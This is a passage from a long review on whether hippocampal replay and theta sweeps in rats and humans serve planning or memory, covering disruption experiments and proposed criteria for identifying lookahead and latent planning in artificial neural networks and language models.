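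They divided each replay into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran into one. They then scored the same replays against the 923 arrangements that were not in place. In 27 of 31 sessions, the real arrangement scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce this result in only one or two sessions. Replays began to conform to the barriers early in each session, even though the rats had previously learned dozens of conflicting layouts.

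Most cells kept their place fields when the barriers moved. Of 2,887 comparisons of a cell's field across two sessions, 58 per cent met the test for stability, and replay by the stable cells alone still followed paths around the barriers. So the cells represented much the same places as before, but fired in a different order during replay.

Planning requires information about which places connect, but an accurate memory of the maze also contains that information. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and colleagues, 2023) showed that simulated replay can follow current barriers even when the model doesn't compare routes to a goal. The model selects experiences by their strength and their similarity to the one just replayed, and it temporarily suppresses those it has already selected. Real replay can also include paths that are no longer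 usable. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, rats continued to replay a detour after it had closed.

Widloski and Foster also have more direct evidence of planning. Rats were more likely to visit the home well after a replay that ended there, and replays matched the rat's next path better than its previous one. As in the earlier arena, though, home was the most reliably rewarded place. A rat that is thinking about home, or is well oriented, might both replay the route and take it even if the replay didn't guide its choice.

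### Human replay when planning helps

In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied how useful planning was from trial to trial. Twenty-four people moved through two separate "worlds" on a screen. Each world had two paths, and each path had three pictures and ended in a payoff of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. Each world also had two start screens, which showed different shapes but led to the same two paths.

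Suppose someone chooses a diamond on one start screen and earns 9 points. If that screen comes up again, they can choose the diamond again, but if the other screen comes up, they have to work out which of its shapes leads to the same path. Planning, or at least some knowledge of how the world is connected, is more useful in the second case. Participants were good at working this out, and a good reward influenced their next choice about equally whichever screen they saw.

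Before choices, MEG recordings contained forward sequences of the pictures at intervals of 70 milliseconds. These sequences were stronger when the start screen had changed since the person's last visit to that world (p = 0.0004). The effect held for both the path they chose and the one they rejected, as expected if they were considering both, but not for paths in the other world.

After people learned how many points they had earned, reverse sequences appeared at intervals of 40 milliseconds. Sequences from the other world were stronger when that world had come up less often in recent trials (p = 0.014). So the same task produced two patterns at different moments, one that fits planning and one that fits memory storage. The memory pattern agrees with *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* (Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues, 2018), which found that people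 at rest replayed objects more if they had remembered them poorly.

Wimmer and colleagues mainly compared trials within the same people, so their comparisons are less vulnerable to the large differences between people that Kern and colleagues found with this method. Still, participants made only one choice per trial, at the start screen, and could have linked a shape directly to its payoff. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't have to go through the pictures one by one, so the sequences may have accompanied planning without being necessary for it.

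### Gain and need

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that a single rule could produce both kinds of replay. *Exploring replay* explains that in their theory each replayed step uses the animal's model of the world to update one stored value, Q(s, a). The brain should replay the step whose update would most increase future reward:

priority(s, a) = gain(s, a) × need(s)

The gain is how much better the animal would choose in situation s after the update:

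gain(s, a) = Σ Q_new(s, b) [ π_new(b | s) − π_old(b | s) ]

The sum runs over every action b available in s. π(b | s) is the probability of choosing b there, before the update (old) or after it (new). Need is how often the animal can expect to be in s, with later visits counting for less:

need(s) = Σ γⁱ P(the animal is in s after i steps)

For example, suppose a rat is two steps from a fork that it will pass once. Its stored values are 5 for turning right and 4 for turning left, and it always takes the turn with the higher value. It has just learned that the left feeder now gives more food, but it hasn't yet updated the value of turning left. Replaying the left turn would raise that value to 9, so the rat would go left instead of right, a gain of 9 − 5 = 4. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the need is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the priority is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. If the rat had only a one-in-ten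 chance of reaching the fork, the priority would be 0.324.

Learning from a surprise produces a gain only if it changes what the animal does. If the right turn is worth 5 and the left turn 4, the rat goes right. An update that raised the right turn's value to 8 would not change that choice, so the gain would be zero. If the update lowered the value to 1, the rat would switch to the left turn, and the gain would be 3. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes an older method in artificial intelligence, prioritized sweeping, which instead gives priority to the situations that lead to a surprising outcome.

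The rule can produce both backward and forward replay. After an unexpected reward, the step just before the reward has the highest gain. Updating that step's value raises the gain of the step before it, so replay runs backwards. When a rat is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, which favours forward replay.

The theory fits several of the positive results. Because the home well moves each day, many of the stored values the rat is about to use are out of date. The updates rely on a model of how places connect, so replay should go around barriers once the rat has learned where they are. The theory also fits the forward sequences that Wimmer and colleagues found. When the start screen changes, the values of its shapes do not yet include the latest reward, but when the same screen returns, experience has already updated them.

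This account has more trouble explaining the replay of old goals in Gillespie and colleagues' maze. Lowering an arm's value has a high gain just after the arm stops providing food, because the rat should then go elsewhere. Within a few trials the rats had stopped favouring the arm, so further updates should have had little gain and the rats had little need for them. Yet replay of the arm peaked several trials after the food moved and stayed high for a long time. Carey's result is also hard for the account to explain, since a thirsty rat has more need of the route to water.

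The planning theory could be repaired by assuming that stored values decay when the animal doesn't use them. Replaying old goals, neglected maze arms and rarely visited worlds would then be useful, because it could restore values the animal was forgetting. But this would bring the theory close to the memory view, and planning and storage would differ mainly in when the animal uses the result.

### Tired cells and the timing of replay

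*The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) complicates the comparison between past and future paths. For three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken. Replay of the past became predominant later in the pause. Successive replays also avoided repeating one another, over a shorter period. A model in which neurons become less excitable after firing reproduced both kinds of avoidance, much as adaptation in other models makes sweeps alternate.

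The 2024 preprint of this work, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, also reports that early in a pause, replays mostly followed the path the rat was about to take. But when that path overlapped with the one just taken, early replays avoided both. If the rat were using replay to plan its route, we would expect it to replay the coming path even when that path led back the way it came.

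So some of replay's apparent preference for future paths may come from avoiding the recent past. If a rat reaches a well from the south and fatigue in the cells that just fired keeps replay from heading south, the remaining sequences will tend to lie closer to the rat's next path, unless that path also goes south. This could exaggerate the contrast that Pfeiffer and Foster found between past and future paths. It would not explain why so many of the replays they recorded ended at the home well.

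The timing is also a problem for the simplest version of gain and need, which predicts that reverse replay of the last run is most useful right after an unexpected reward. Fatigue lasting three seconds probably can't explain all of Gillespie and colleagues' data, since their rats waited up to 20 seconds in the central ports and still seldom replayed the arm from the previous trial.

Recent reviews and models have moved towards the memory view. *Awake replay* (2025) finds "only marginal evidence" that replay in waking rodents guides immediate decisions. It favours the idea that replay trains other brain areas for later behaviour and marks memories for strengthening during sleep. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (January 2026) reproduces many findings with a model of memory retrieval that is not designed to improve the animal's choices, though other brain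 areas could sometimes use the retrieved memories. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025), replay builds a map around the home well that later guides the rat back, so it helps with future journeys but need not predict the next one.

### What separates the positive and negative results

| Experiment | What the next choice required | Recently well-rewarded place | Replay before the choice |
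|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer and Foster | A route from a new starting point | Home well | Matched the coming path, to home or elsewhere |
| Widloski and Foster | A route around newly placed barriers | Home well | Home visits more likely after replays ending there |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Memory for one of eight familiar arms | Previous goal arm | Favoured the previous goal; no consistent link to the choice |
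| Carey and others | A familiar left or right turn | The arm preferred the day before | Leaned away from the preferred outcome |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Linking a start screen to a known path | Changed as payoffs drifted | Stronger when the start screen had changed |

In all four rat experiments, replay favoured a place where the rats had often been rewarded. That place was also the next goal on trips home in the two open arenas, but usually not in the other two mazes, so much of the disagreement may come from where the researchers put the food. But reward history does not easily explain why replay matched the rats' trips away from home in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, or why people's forward sequences were stronger when the start screen changed.

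The positive rat results also come from tasks in which the animal had to find a route, while the clearest negative results come from familiar mazes with one path to each destination. This difference seems important, because a rat that already knows the way has less to plan. But the two sets of experiments differ in reward history too, so we can't tell from them which difference matters.

Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay just before a run to a reward, or just after arrival, favoured the current route, while replay during long pauses did not. The route-related replays predicted how accurately the rats would choose. A study that pools long pauses with the moments before departure could miss such a link between replay and choice, although Gillespie and colleagues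 found none even in the last replay before each choice. The studies also select events differently. Widloski and Foster counted about 6 per cent of their candidate events as replays, while Gillespie and colleagues found continuous spatial content in about 95 per cent of ripples.

Researchers could combine the two designs by putting movable barriers in an open arena and changing the rewarded well several times within a session. Old goals would keep their history of reward, but the rat would need a new route to the current one. If replay traced that route on the first few trips, before the new well had given many rewards, reward history would be a poor explanation. If replay kept tracing paths to the old well while the rat ran to the new one, the original open-arena result would look much more like memory.

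## What happens when sweeps or replays are disrupted?

A rat that knows where it wants to go might produce matching sweeps and replays as a by-product. Suppose that on half of its trials a rat remembers food on the left, and on the other half it remembers food on the right. Its sweeps go to the remembered side 80 per cent of the time and it turns to that side 90 per cent of the time, but the sweeps have no effect on the turn. The rat will turn left on 74 per cent of trials after a leftward sweep (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and on 26 per cent after a rightward one. The sweeps predict the choice quite well, but forcing every sweep to go left would still leave the rat turning left only half the time.

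Researchers have to change the sweeps to find out whether they matter. Ideally, they would replace a sweep into the left arm of a maze with one into the right arm and leave everything else alone, including the place fields, the theta rhythm and the rat's memory of its last trip. In artificial networks, activation patching comes close to this by replacing part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input. Experiments on brains are less precise, and most disrupt sequences over many trials. If an animal then chooses badly, it may have failed to learn the task, to recall what it did last, or to compare its options.

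### Shortening and lengthening ripples

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, interrupted ripples while rats learned the same kind of alternation task that Kay and colleagues used, on a W-shaped track. The rats had to remember their previous trip on outbound trials, from the centre arm to a side arm, but on inbound trials they only had to return to the centre, which was always correct.

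Whenever a computer detected a ripple, an electrical pulse to the hippocampus cut it short. Control rats received their pulses after a short delay, outside the ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples did worse than the controls on outbound trials but not on inbound ones. The pulses alone don't explain the deficit, because the controls received them too. A general loss of motivation doesn't explain it either, because that would have affected inbound trials as well.

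Other researchers later lengthened ripples in rats running a similar maze, with a 20-second wait before each outbound choice. They made hippocampal cells sensitive to light and switched on a light for a tenth of a second whenever a ripple began, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. The rats made more correct outbound choices in these sessions than in sessions with no light or with light 0.4 to 1 second after each ripple. Inbound performance again stayed the same.

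The cells that joined in during the extra time often had place fields in the side arms and tended to represent the same arm as cells that had fired earlier in the ripple. Light delivered at random moments recruited cells that carried little information about place. So the light probably let the hippocampus continue a sequence it had already started, and the researchers did not choose where that sequence went. Most ripples occurred during the wait, when a rat could have been planning its next turn or remembering its last one. Either would improve its outbound choices.

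In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024) separated learning a task from using recent memories. They first taught rats the general rules, then interrupted ripples while the rats applied those rules to a new set of places on every trial or every day. Each of the three tasks had five rats.

| Task | What the rat had to remember | Measure | Ripples interrupted | Delayed pulses | No pulses |
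|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four of eight arms, then the other four | The arms already visited, for about a minute | Trials without a mistake | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Find the four arms with food | The same four arms for the rest of the day | Visits per trial late in the session (4 is perfect) | 4.42 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Visit four arms in a set order | That day's order | Runs of five visits without a mistake, late in the session | 67% | 71% | 63% |

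None of these differences was significant. The task in the top row comes closest to testing choice, because the rats had to use a fresh memory every time they picked an arm. Their performance suggests that a rat doesn't need ripples to choose between familiar places, which agrees with the weak link between replay and choice that Gillespie and colleagues found.

The experiment could still have missed an effect. In that task, the confidence interval for trials with interrupted ripples runs from 57 to 77 per cent, so a moderate loss is possible. Deceuninck and colleagues also had no task in which the pulses impaired performance, although the same method had weakened rats' memories in their earlier work. The pulses came late because a computer can detect a ripple only after it has started. By then, about a third of a long ripple had passed, and more than half of a shorter one. The pulses also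 would not have interrupted replay that occurred without ripples, which Widloski and Foster found in a different spatial task.

To reconcile these results with those from the W-track, Deceuninck and colleagues suggest that awake ripples work slowly, over hours or longer. Interrupting them would then harm rats that are still learning the alternation rule but not rats that already know what to do. They also mention that ripples may support short-term memory only while a task is new. Under either explanation, the W-track results are better evidence about learning than about how a trained rat makes a choice.

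Experiments on rest and sleep suggest that ripples also have a slower effect on memory. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that rats did worse on a spatial task when researchers eliminated ripples after training. In one such experiment, described in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, rats slept after learning where food was in an eight-arm maze. Rats that received pulses during ripples, which interrupted them, learned more slowly than rats that received pulses between ripples. Because the rats were asleep, the ripples could not have been guiding an immediate choice and presumably helped by strengthening the memory.

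### Disrupting theta sweeps

In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, Joshi and colleagues disrupted sweeps without disturbing replay. They made certain cells light-sensitive in the medial septum, which paces the theta rhythm. While a rat ran, a computer tracked its theta waves and sent light pulses during their rising phase, when place cells normally fire least. Theta weakened within about a fifth of a second. The place cells kept their fields, but their firing within each cycle lost much of its usual order.

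Four rats received this treatment from their first moments on a W-track. The light was on for the first and last thirds of each session. The treated rats did much worse than eight control rats on outbound trials (p = 0.01), and they returned to the arm they had just visited about as often as expected by chance. The difference on inbound trials was not significant, though four rats are too few to rule out a modest one. Ripples and replay during pauses on the track looked the same in both groups, so intact replay was not enough for the rats to learn the outbound rule.

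This is the best causal evidence that sweeps matter for behaviour, but it doesn't show what sweeps do. The treated rats never learned to alternate. They might have failed to learn the rule, forgotten which arm they had come from, or remembered both and been unable to use them at the fork. In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer suggested that the rats might have had a working-memory problem rather than a learning problem. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have traditionally described deficits on alternation tasks as working-memory problems.

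Near the fork, the positions decoded from the treated rats' cells reached as far from the animal as they did in the controls, but the cells represented distant places at irregular times. This counts against the idea that the rats failed because they could no longer represent their options. Joshi and colleagues think that regular timing may help the brain strengthen connections between cells, in which case sweeps could be necessary for learning without taking part in the choice. The treated rats also spent longer near the fork on outbound trials, a median of 1.5 seconds compared with 0.7 for the controls, as one would expect if they didn't know which way to go.

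The rats did not recover when the light went off in the middle of each session, and their sweeps stayed disordered. Joshi and colleagues suggest that disrupting sweeps in a new place has lasting effects on learning. But theta had not fully recovered during those periods either, so the stimulation may simply have had a lingering effect. The medial septum also sends signals outside the hippocampus, so the light may have disturbed the timing of cells there too.

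Experiments on trained animals come closer to testing recall. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* used irregular light pulses to disrupt theta in mice. The mice got worse at retrieving recent memories, even though their hippocampal cells still represented place and time. The scrambling did not change the strength, frequency or duration of ripples. Other groups have found that disrupting theta makes animals worse at tasks they already know. Poor learning cannot explain those results, but earlier work of this kind mostly measured the theta rhythm rather than the sweeps within it.

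Another experiment used light to disturb the order in which place cells fired as rats ran along particular paths in a new maze, while single cells kept their place fields. Neuroscience News' *Unlocking the Dual Memory Codes of the Hippocampus* describes this work by Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz and others, published in 2023. They distinguish an associative code, the groups of cells that fire together at a place, from a predictive code, the order in which those groups fire along a route.

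The rats could still learn that a particular place came with a reward, but they did badly at a foraging task in which they had to find a new path every day. We would expect this result if planning depends on sequences, but also if the rats couldn't store the order of places along a new path.

The disruption also carried over into sleep. Groups of cells that represented places in the maze became active together again, but no longer in the order of the route. Replay of familiar routes remained normal. Because both the sweeps and the later replay of new routes were damaged, we can't tell from the foraging result alone which of them the rats needed. Joshi and colleagues' rats had trouble learning even with normal replay, so damaged sweeps may have been enough. It is unclear why replay remained normal in only one of the experiments, but the researchers stimulated the medial septum in that experiment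 and the entorhinal cortex in the other.

### Rewarding rats for representing distant places

Researchers can also reward an animal for producing a chosen pattern of hippocampal activity. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, did this with rats on a treadmill in a virtual arena. The rats first ran to a series of visible goals while a decoder learned to infer their position from their place cells. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill and used the decoded position to move the rat through the arena, so it could reach a goal only by producing the activity for places nearer the goal.

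Three of the four rats managed it, averaging 15 seconds per trip, compared with 7 when running. In 10 of 161 trials, they reached the goal while keeping still. In a second task, the rats stayed at the centre of the arena and used the same kind of activity to move a virtual object to a goal and hold it there. When the researchers randomly reassigned the goals in a later analysis, the recorded paths fitted the new goals much less well, so the rats were not just wandering through their mental maps until they hit the target.

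This control was much slower than a sweep or a replay. The decoder combined 1.5 or 5 seconds of activity at a time, and removing the brief bursts in which replay occurs did not change performance in the object task. Lai and colleagues say it is still unknown whether animals can control the content of replay. They point out that replay also happens in sleep, so the brain can produce a path without the animal intending it.

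The rats in that experiment could see the goal and usually turned towards it. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) gave rats no such cue. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then stayed near a port at its centre. If their place cells represented the far end of a target arm, a tone sounded and they could collect a reward at the port. The target arm changed every three days. Representations of the target became about twice as common as in sessions where the rats earned similar rewards for turning their heads.

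Only 1 to 4 per cent of these representations were sweeps that moved step by step along the arm. Between 65 and 75 per cent contained only the target or jumped to it from the rat's position. Representations of the near end of the arm did not become more common.

Both experiments show that rats can activate the representation of a distant place when rewarded for it. This ability would be useful for deliberation, but the experiments don't show that rats use it to decide. The researchers built the connection between the representation and its result by having a computer move the rat or play the tone. We don't yet know whether a rat's own brain makes a similar connection at a fork.

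### Has anyone changed a choice by rewriting a sweep?

None of these experiments appears to have replaced the content of a single sweep or replay and then observed the animal turn a different way. The closest evidence comes from earlier work cited by Coulter and colleagues, in which artificially activating an animal's representation of a remote place was enough to produce behaviour associated with that place. This suggests that place-cell activity can influence what an animal does. But activating the representation of one place is different from changing a sequence, and the animal could respond to it as it would to a familiar signal, without comparing options.

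Researchers can already control some features of sweeps. In rats on a straight track, Joshi and colleagues used regular light pulses to change how often sweeps occurred, and the sweeps appeared to follow rates from 6 to 12 a second. This changes a sweep's timing but not its destination. In the work on the two hemispheres, suppressing parasubicular cells on one side of the brain biased sweeps to the left or right, which could help test whether sweeps affect a rat's choices. Researchers could suppress these cells on randomly chosen trials while a rat waits at a fork, stop before it moves, and see whether it turns in the direction of the sweeps. They would also have to check that the suppression doesn't make rats veer to one side when there is nothing to choose.

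Such an experiment could also test for deliberation, if the rat knew that one arm was empty. If sweeps simply pull a rat in the direction they point, extra sweeps into the empty arm should make it go there more often. If the rat uses sweeps to work out what each arm offers, the extra sweeps should not make the empty arm more attractive.

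## What would count as lookahead in an artificial network?

No one seems to have replaced the content of a single sweep in a rat, but the equivalent experiment is routine in artificial networks. Researchers can record every unit, then rerun the network on the same input with any part of its activity replaced. It is harder to know what to look for, because a network has no theta rhythm and information about the future can appear in its activity for reasons unrelated to lookahead.

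### Matching the parts

| In the rat | In a network |
|---|---|
| Places that the cells represent | Board states, moves or words that the activations represent |
| Decoder | Probe |
| Arms of a maze | Branches, such as legal moves or possible words |
| Time within a theta cycle | Ticks, layers or token positions |
| Disrupting the cells | Activation patching or steering |

Probes match the decoders used on rats less closely than they appear to. Neuroscientists train their decoders on the rat's present position, whereas researchers who study networks often train a probe directly on the later event, such as a word the model will write eight tokens later. That probe can succeed by picking up anything that reliably precedes the word, even if the network doesn't represent the word itself. To follow the rat method more closely, researchers would train the probe on present states and then apply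 it at moments when the network might be representing a different state.

Ticks are the closest match for time within a theta cycle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent runs three ticks before each move while the board stays the same, so any change in the network between those ticks comes from its own computation. But such a change need not involve the future. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes another network built around ticks, and *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a version that runs for 50 ticks to classify one photograph. A photograph has no future events to look ahead to, so the changes over those ticks are at most steps towards an answer.

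The layers of a feed-forward network run in a fixed order, so a sweep could occur across layers rather than time steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) analysed a 15-layer network with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. On hard puzzles, the square of a later move mattered most in the middle layers, and the square of the immediate move mattered most in the late layers. This order is the opposite of a theta sweep's and closer to reverse replay, so a search for sweeps across layers should allow for both directions.

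Token positions are a less natural match. Each new token is an action as well as a step in time, so moving along a text resembles the rat's running more than a sweep within one theta cycle. Activity at one token would resemble a sweep if it represented words several tokens later. Hesitation also has no good counterpart here, because a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for an easy token as for a hard one. It can do more computation only by producing more tokens.

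### Several futures at once

A rat's sweeps represent one arm of a maze at a time, but a transformer can represent several paths at once. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on maps of one-way links between points. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next point on a route, so it had to do any searching within a single forward pass.

The trained networks searched from every point at once. The activations for each point held the set of points reachable from it, and each layer enlarged these sets by merging them. Suppose nine points lie in a row, and each point's set already includes the next four. In the next layer, the network can add point 5's set to point 1's, which extends point 1's reach to point 9. It can add point 6's set to point 2's at the same time.

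Reach can therefore grow exponentially with depth. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for any k of 3 or more, a transformer with k layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Six layers are enough for 9 steps and ten layers for 129. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can succeed only for a simpler two-layer search, which writes out its path and backtracks from dead ends.

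A network that searches in parallel never represents the route one step at a time. A decoder like those used on rats would show a widening range of positions instead of a single moving point, so the absence of a sweep is no evidence against lookahead in a transformer. A better sign of parallel search would be a set of reachable states that grows from layer to layer.

It is less clear whether language models hold several lines of reasoning in a single vector. Some models reason by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that the evidence in such states was spread over about three or four reasoning paths on average. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of multiple paths in one state only in models trained from scratch. In fine-tuned models and those with no extra training, the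 candidates collapsed into one or the model relied on shortcuts. The two papers seem to disagree about fine-tuned models, so each model needs its own test for parallel futures.

### Why a future can be decodable without lookahead

Habit is the simplest alternative explanation to lookahead. If a rat always turns right at the second junction, its position at the start of the maze predicts where it will be ten seconds later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, although the task requires no planning.

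A task may also need less lookahead than it seems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* measures the lookahead a task needs as the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. If the goal is five steps away but the only wrong branch ends after two, a network can choose correctly by searching two steps and ruling that branch out. In randomly generated maps, the measure was usually 1 or 2.

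A subtler alternative is the successor representation, a stored forecast of which states will follow the present one. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as

M(s, u) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = u) | s₀ = s ]

Here s is the current state, u is a possible later state, and the sum runs over time steps t from 0 onwards. The term 1(sₜ₊₁ = u) is 1 if the agent is in u at step t + 1 and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the paths the agent takes under its usual policy, and γ gives later visits less weight.

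Suppose a rat always runs from A to B to C, where the trial ends, and γ is 0.9. Then M(A, B) is 1, because B comes next, and M(A, C) is 0.9, because C comes one step later. M(B, C) is 1. The value of a state is the sum of these forecasts, each multiplied by the reward R in the state it refers to:

V(s) = Σ M(s, u) R(u)

If C holds a reward of 10, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent can learn M from experience with almost the same update that it would use for Q, counting visits instead of rewards:

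M(s, u) ← M(s, u) + α [ 1(s′ = u) + γ M(s′, u) − M(s, u) ]

At A, a probe could recover both B and C, with B stronger, even though the agent has not simulated anything. A probe could also recover alternative paths without any simulation. If a rat turns right at a fork on four trials out of five, its forecast there is 0.8 for the right arm and 0.2 for the left. Both arms appear in the forecast, but only because it reflects how often the rat takes each one.

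The successor representation also weakens a familiar test for model-based choice. The thirsty rat that goes straight to the water could be using a successor representation that stores separate forecasts for each turn. It would only need to multiply the old forecasts by the new rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) develops several such accounts, in which a system that learns much like a model-free one can produce behaviour that looks model-based.

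Changing the connections between states is a better test. If a wall closes the path from B to C, an agent that relies on stored forecasts still has M(A, C) = 0.9 and still values A at 9 until it relearns them. An agent that computes consequences from an up-to-date transition model can lower the value of A immediately. For the same reason, a network that solves mazes it has never seen can't be relying on a stored forecast for each place in them.

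This alternative applies to the brain too. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* describes the successor representation as a powerful model of place and grid cells, and extends it to cells in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. But the successor representation is a table of forecasts, which doesn't produce a rapid sequence by itself, so a theta sweep would need another mechanism.

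### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In a language model, information about later tokens could also be a side effect of predicting the present one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two hypotheses. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at the present token that is useless there but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are best for predicting the present token also help later. For example, a model might represent that a text is about medicine because this helps it predict the next word, and the same information might help it predict "patient" ten words later.

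Pre-caching can develop because training minimises the total error over a whole text:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce both the prediction error there, ℓᵢ, and the errors at all later positions, because later positions read the activations at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which blocks the influence of the later errors. The myopia gap is the error of a myopically trained model minus that of an ordinary one. A large gap indicates that pre-caching helps.

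They built a task in which it should help a great deal. At each position, the network receives a number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct answer is simply xₙ. If it is on, the answer depends on the ten previous numbers:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network would struggle to compute ten sines at once. It does much better if it pre-caches, computing sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, before it needs the result, and adding up the stored values later. The network learned this solution under ordinary training but not under myopic training. On ordinary text, the gap between the two training methods was small for the early language model GPT-2, and pre-caching became more important in larger models.

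However, the myopia gap does not measure lookahead. A network that stores a sine for later use is pre-caching but not looking ahead, because the sine does not represent a later event or affect the present output. A network can also look ahead without pre-caching. Suppose a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". Representing "accountant" helps it choose "an" over "a" straight away, so even myopic training could produce that representation.

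### Definitions of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires the network to represent a word or concept beyond the next token, and this representation must cause the network to produce that word or concept. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the network to produce a context in which the later word or concept fits. "Backward" means working back from a goal, not reverse order in time.

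The accountant example could meet both conditions, since the representation of "accountant" might lead the model to write both "an" and "accountant". "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only the condition for forward planning. A model may represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it can predict "is" without that representation.

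*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms slightly differently. In forward planning, a model forms early representations that encode properties of a later goal word. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the words in between. Planning is successful if the representations help cause the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely. Under these definitions, unlike Hanna and Ameisen's, a representation can count as forward planning before anyone has shown that it causes anything.

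In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ask where in a network a plan is located. They study rhyming couplets, in which a first line ending in "fright" might lead to a second ending in "night". A layer and token position holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe there predicts the second rhyme word much better than probes at other positions do. It is a causally active site if replacing its activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme.

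The distinction matters because a network that attends from the line break back to "fright" will have the rhyme sound in its activations at the line break, even if no later computation uses it from there. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, including some with a strong probe signal, the activations at the line break had little or no causal effect.

To count as lookahead, the activity at a site must affect the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Replacing the activity at "fright" could change the final rhyme because the model later attends to that word, without having selected "night" in advance. Even at the line break, replacing the activity might change only the last word of the second line.

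These definitions allow a plan with only one option. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires their Sokoban agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) distinguish being forward-looking from being branch-aware, which means keeping several possible futures available before committing to one. In their path-finding task, the model's activity before it answered carried more information about a correct path it didn't output than about a decoy path. This result is evidence that alternatives are present, but not that the network compares them.

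### Five criteria, from weak to strong

| Criterion | What to find in a network | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Future content is present | A probe recovers a later state or word better from the activations than from the input alone | Habit, successor representation, breadcrumbs |
| It is ordered in time | Successive ticks, layers or tokens represent successive steps, forwards or backwards | A fixed scan, or a learned sequence that runs automatically |
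| It covers alternatives | The activity represents branches the network doesn't take | A record of how often the network takes each branch |
| It changes with the goal | A new goal changes the represented path at once, and the path avoids new obstacles | A goal vector, if the path ignores obstacles; a successor representation, if only the rewards change |
| It is used | Replacing the future content changes the present choice to suit | A fixed response to that content, without any comparison of options |

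A network doesn't have to meet all five to look ahead. Order in time would make the signal resemble a sweep, but a parallel search doesn't need it. A network that computes a single good continuation and chooses its present word accordingly is looking ahead without covering alternatives. The representation does have to affect the present choice, because one that only helps produce a later word could be stored preparation. To deliberate in the neuroscientists' sense, the network would also have to represent at least two branches, and changing the predicted outcome of one should change which branch it takes.

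## Do artificial networks produce replay-like sequences?

Several artificial networks produce replay-like sequences, including some that have no goal and make no choices. Most of them are models of the hippocampus. In one study, the designers gave an agent a way to simulate routes and then studied how it used that ability. In others, sequences appeared after training on a task that didn't require them. In all these studies, "replay" means activity that the network generates by itself, whereas machine-learning researchers usually use the word to mean saving past experiences in a buffer and training on them again.

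### An agent that can simulate a route

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent on a 4 × 4 maze with a hidden goal. Each episode lasts 20 simulated seconds. When the agent finds the goal, it earns a reward and jumps to a random square, then can return to the goal for more. The walls and the goal change with every episode, so routes memorised in earlier episodes don't help.

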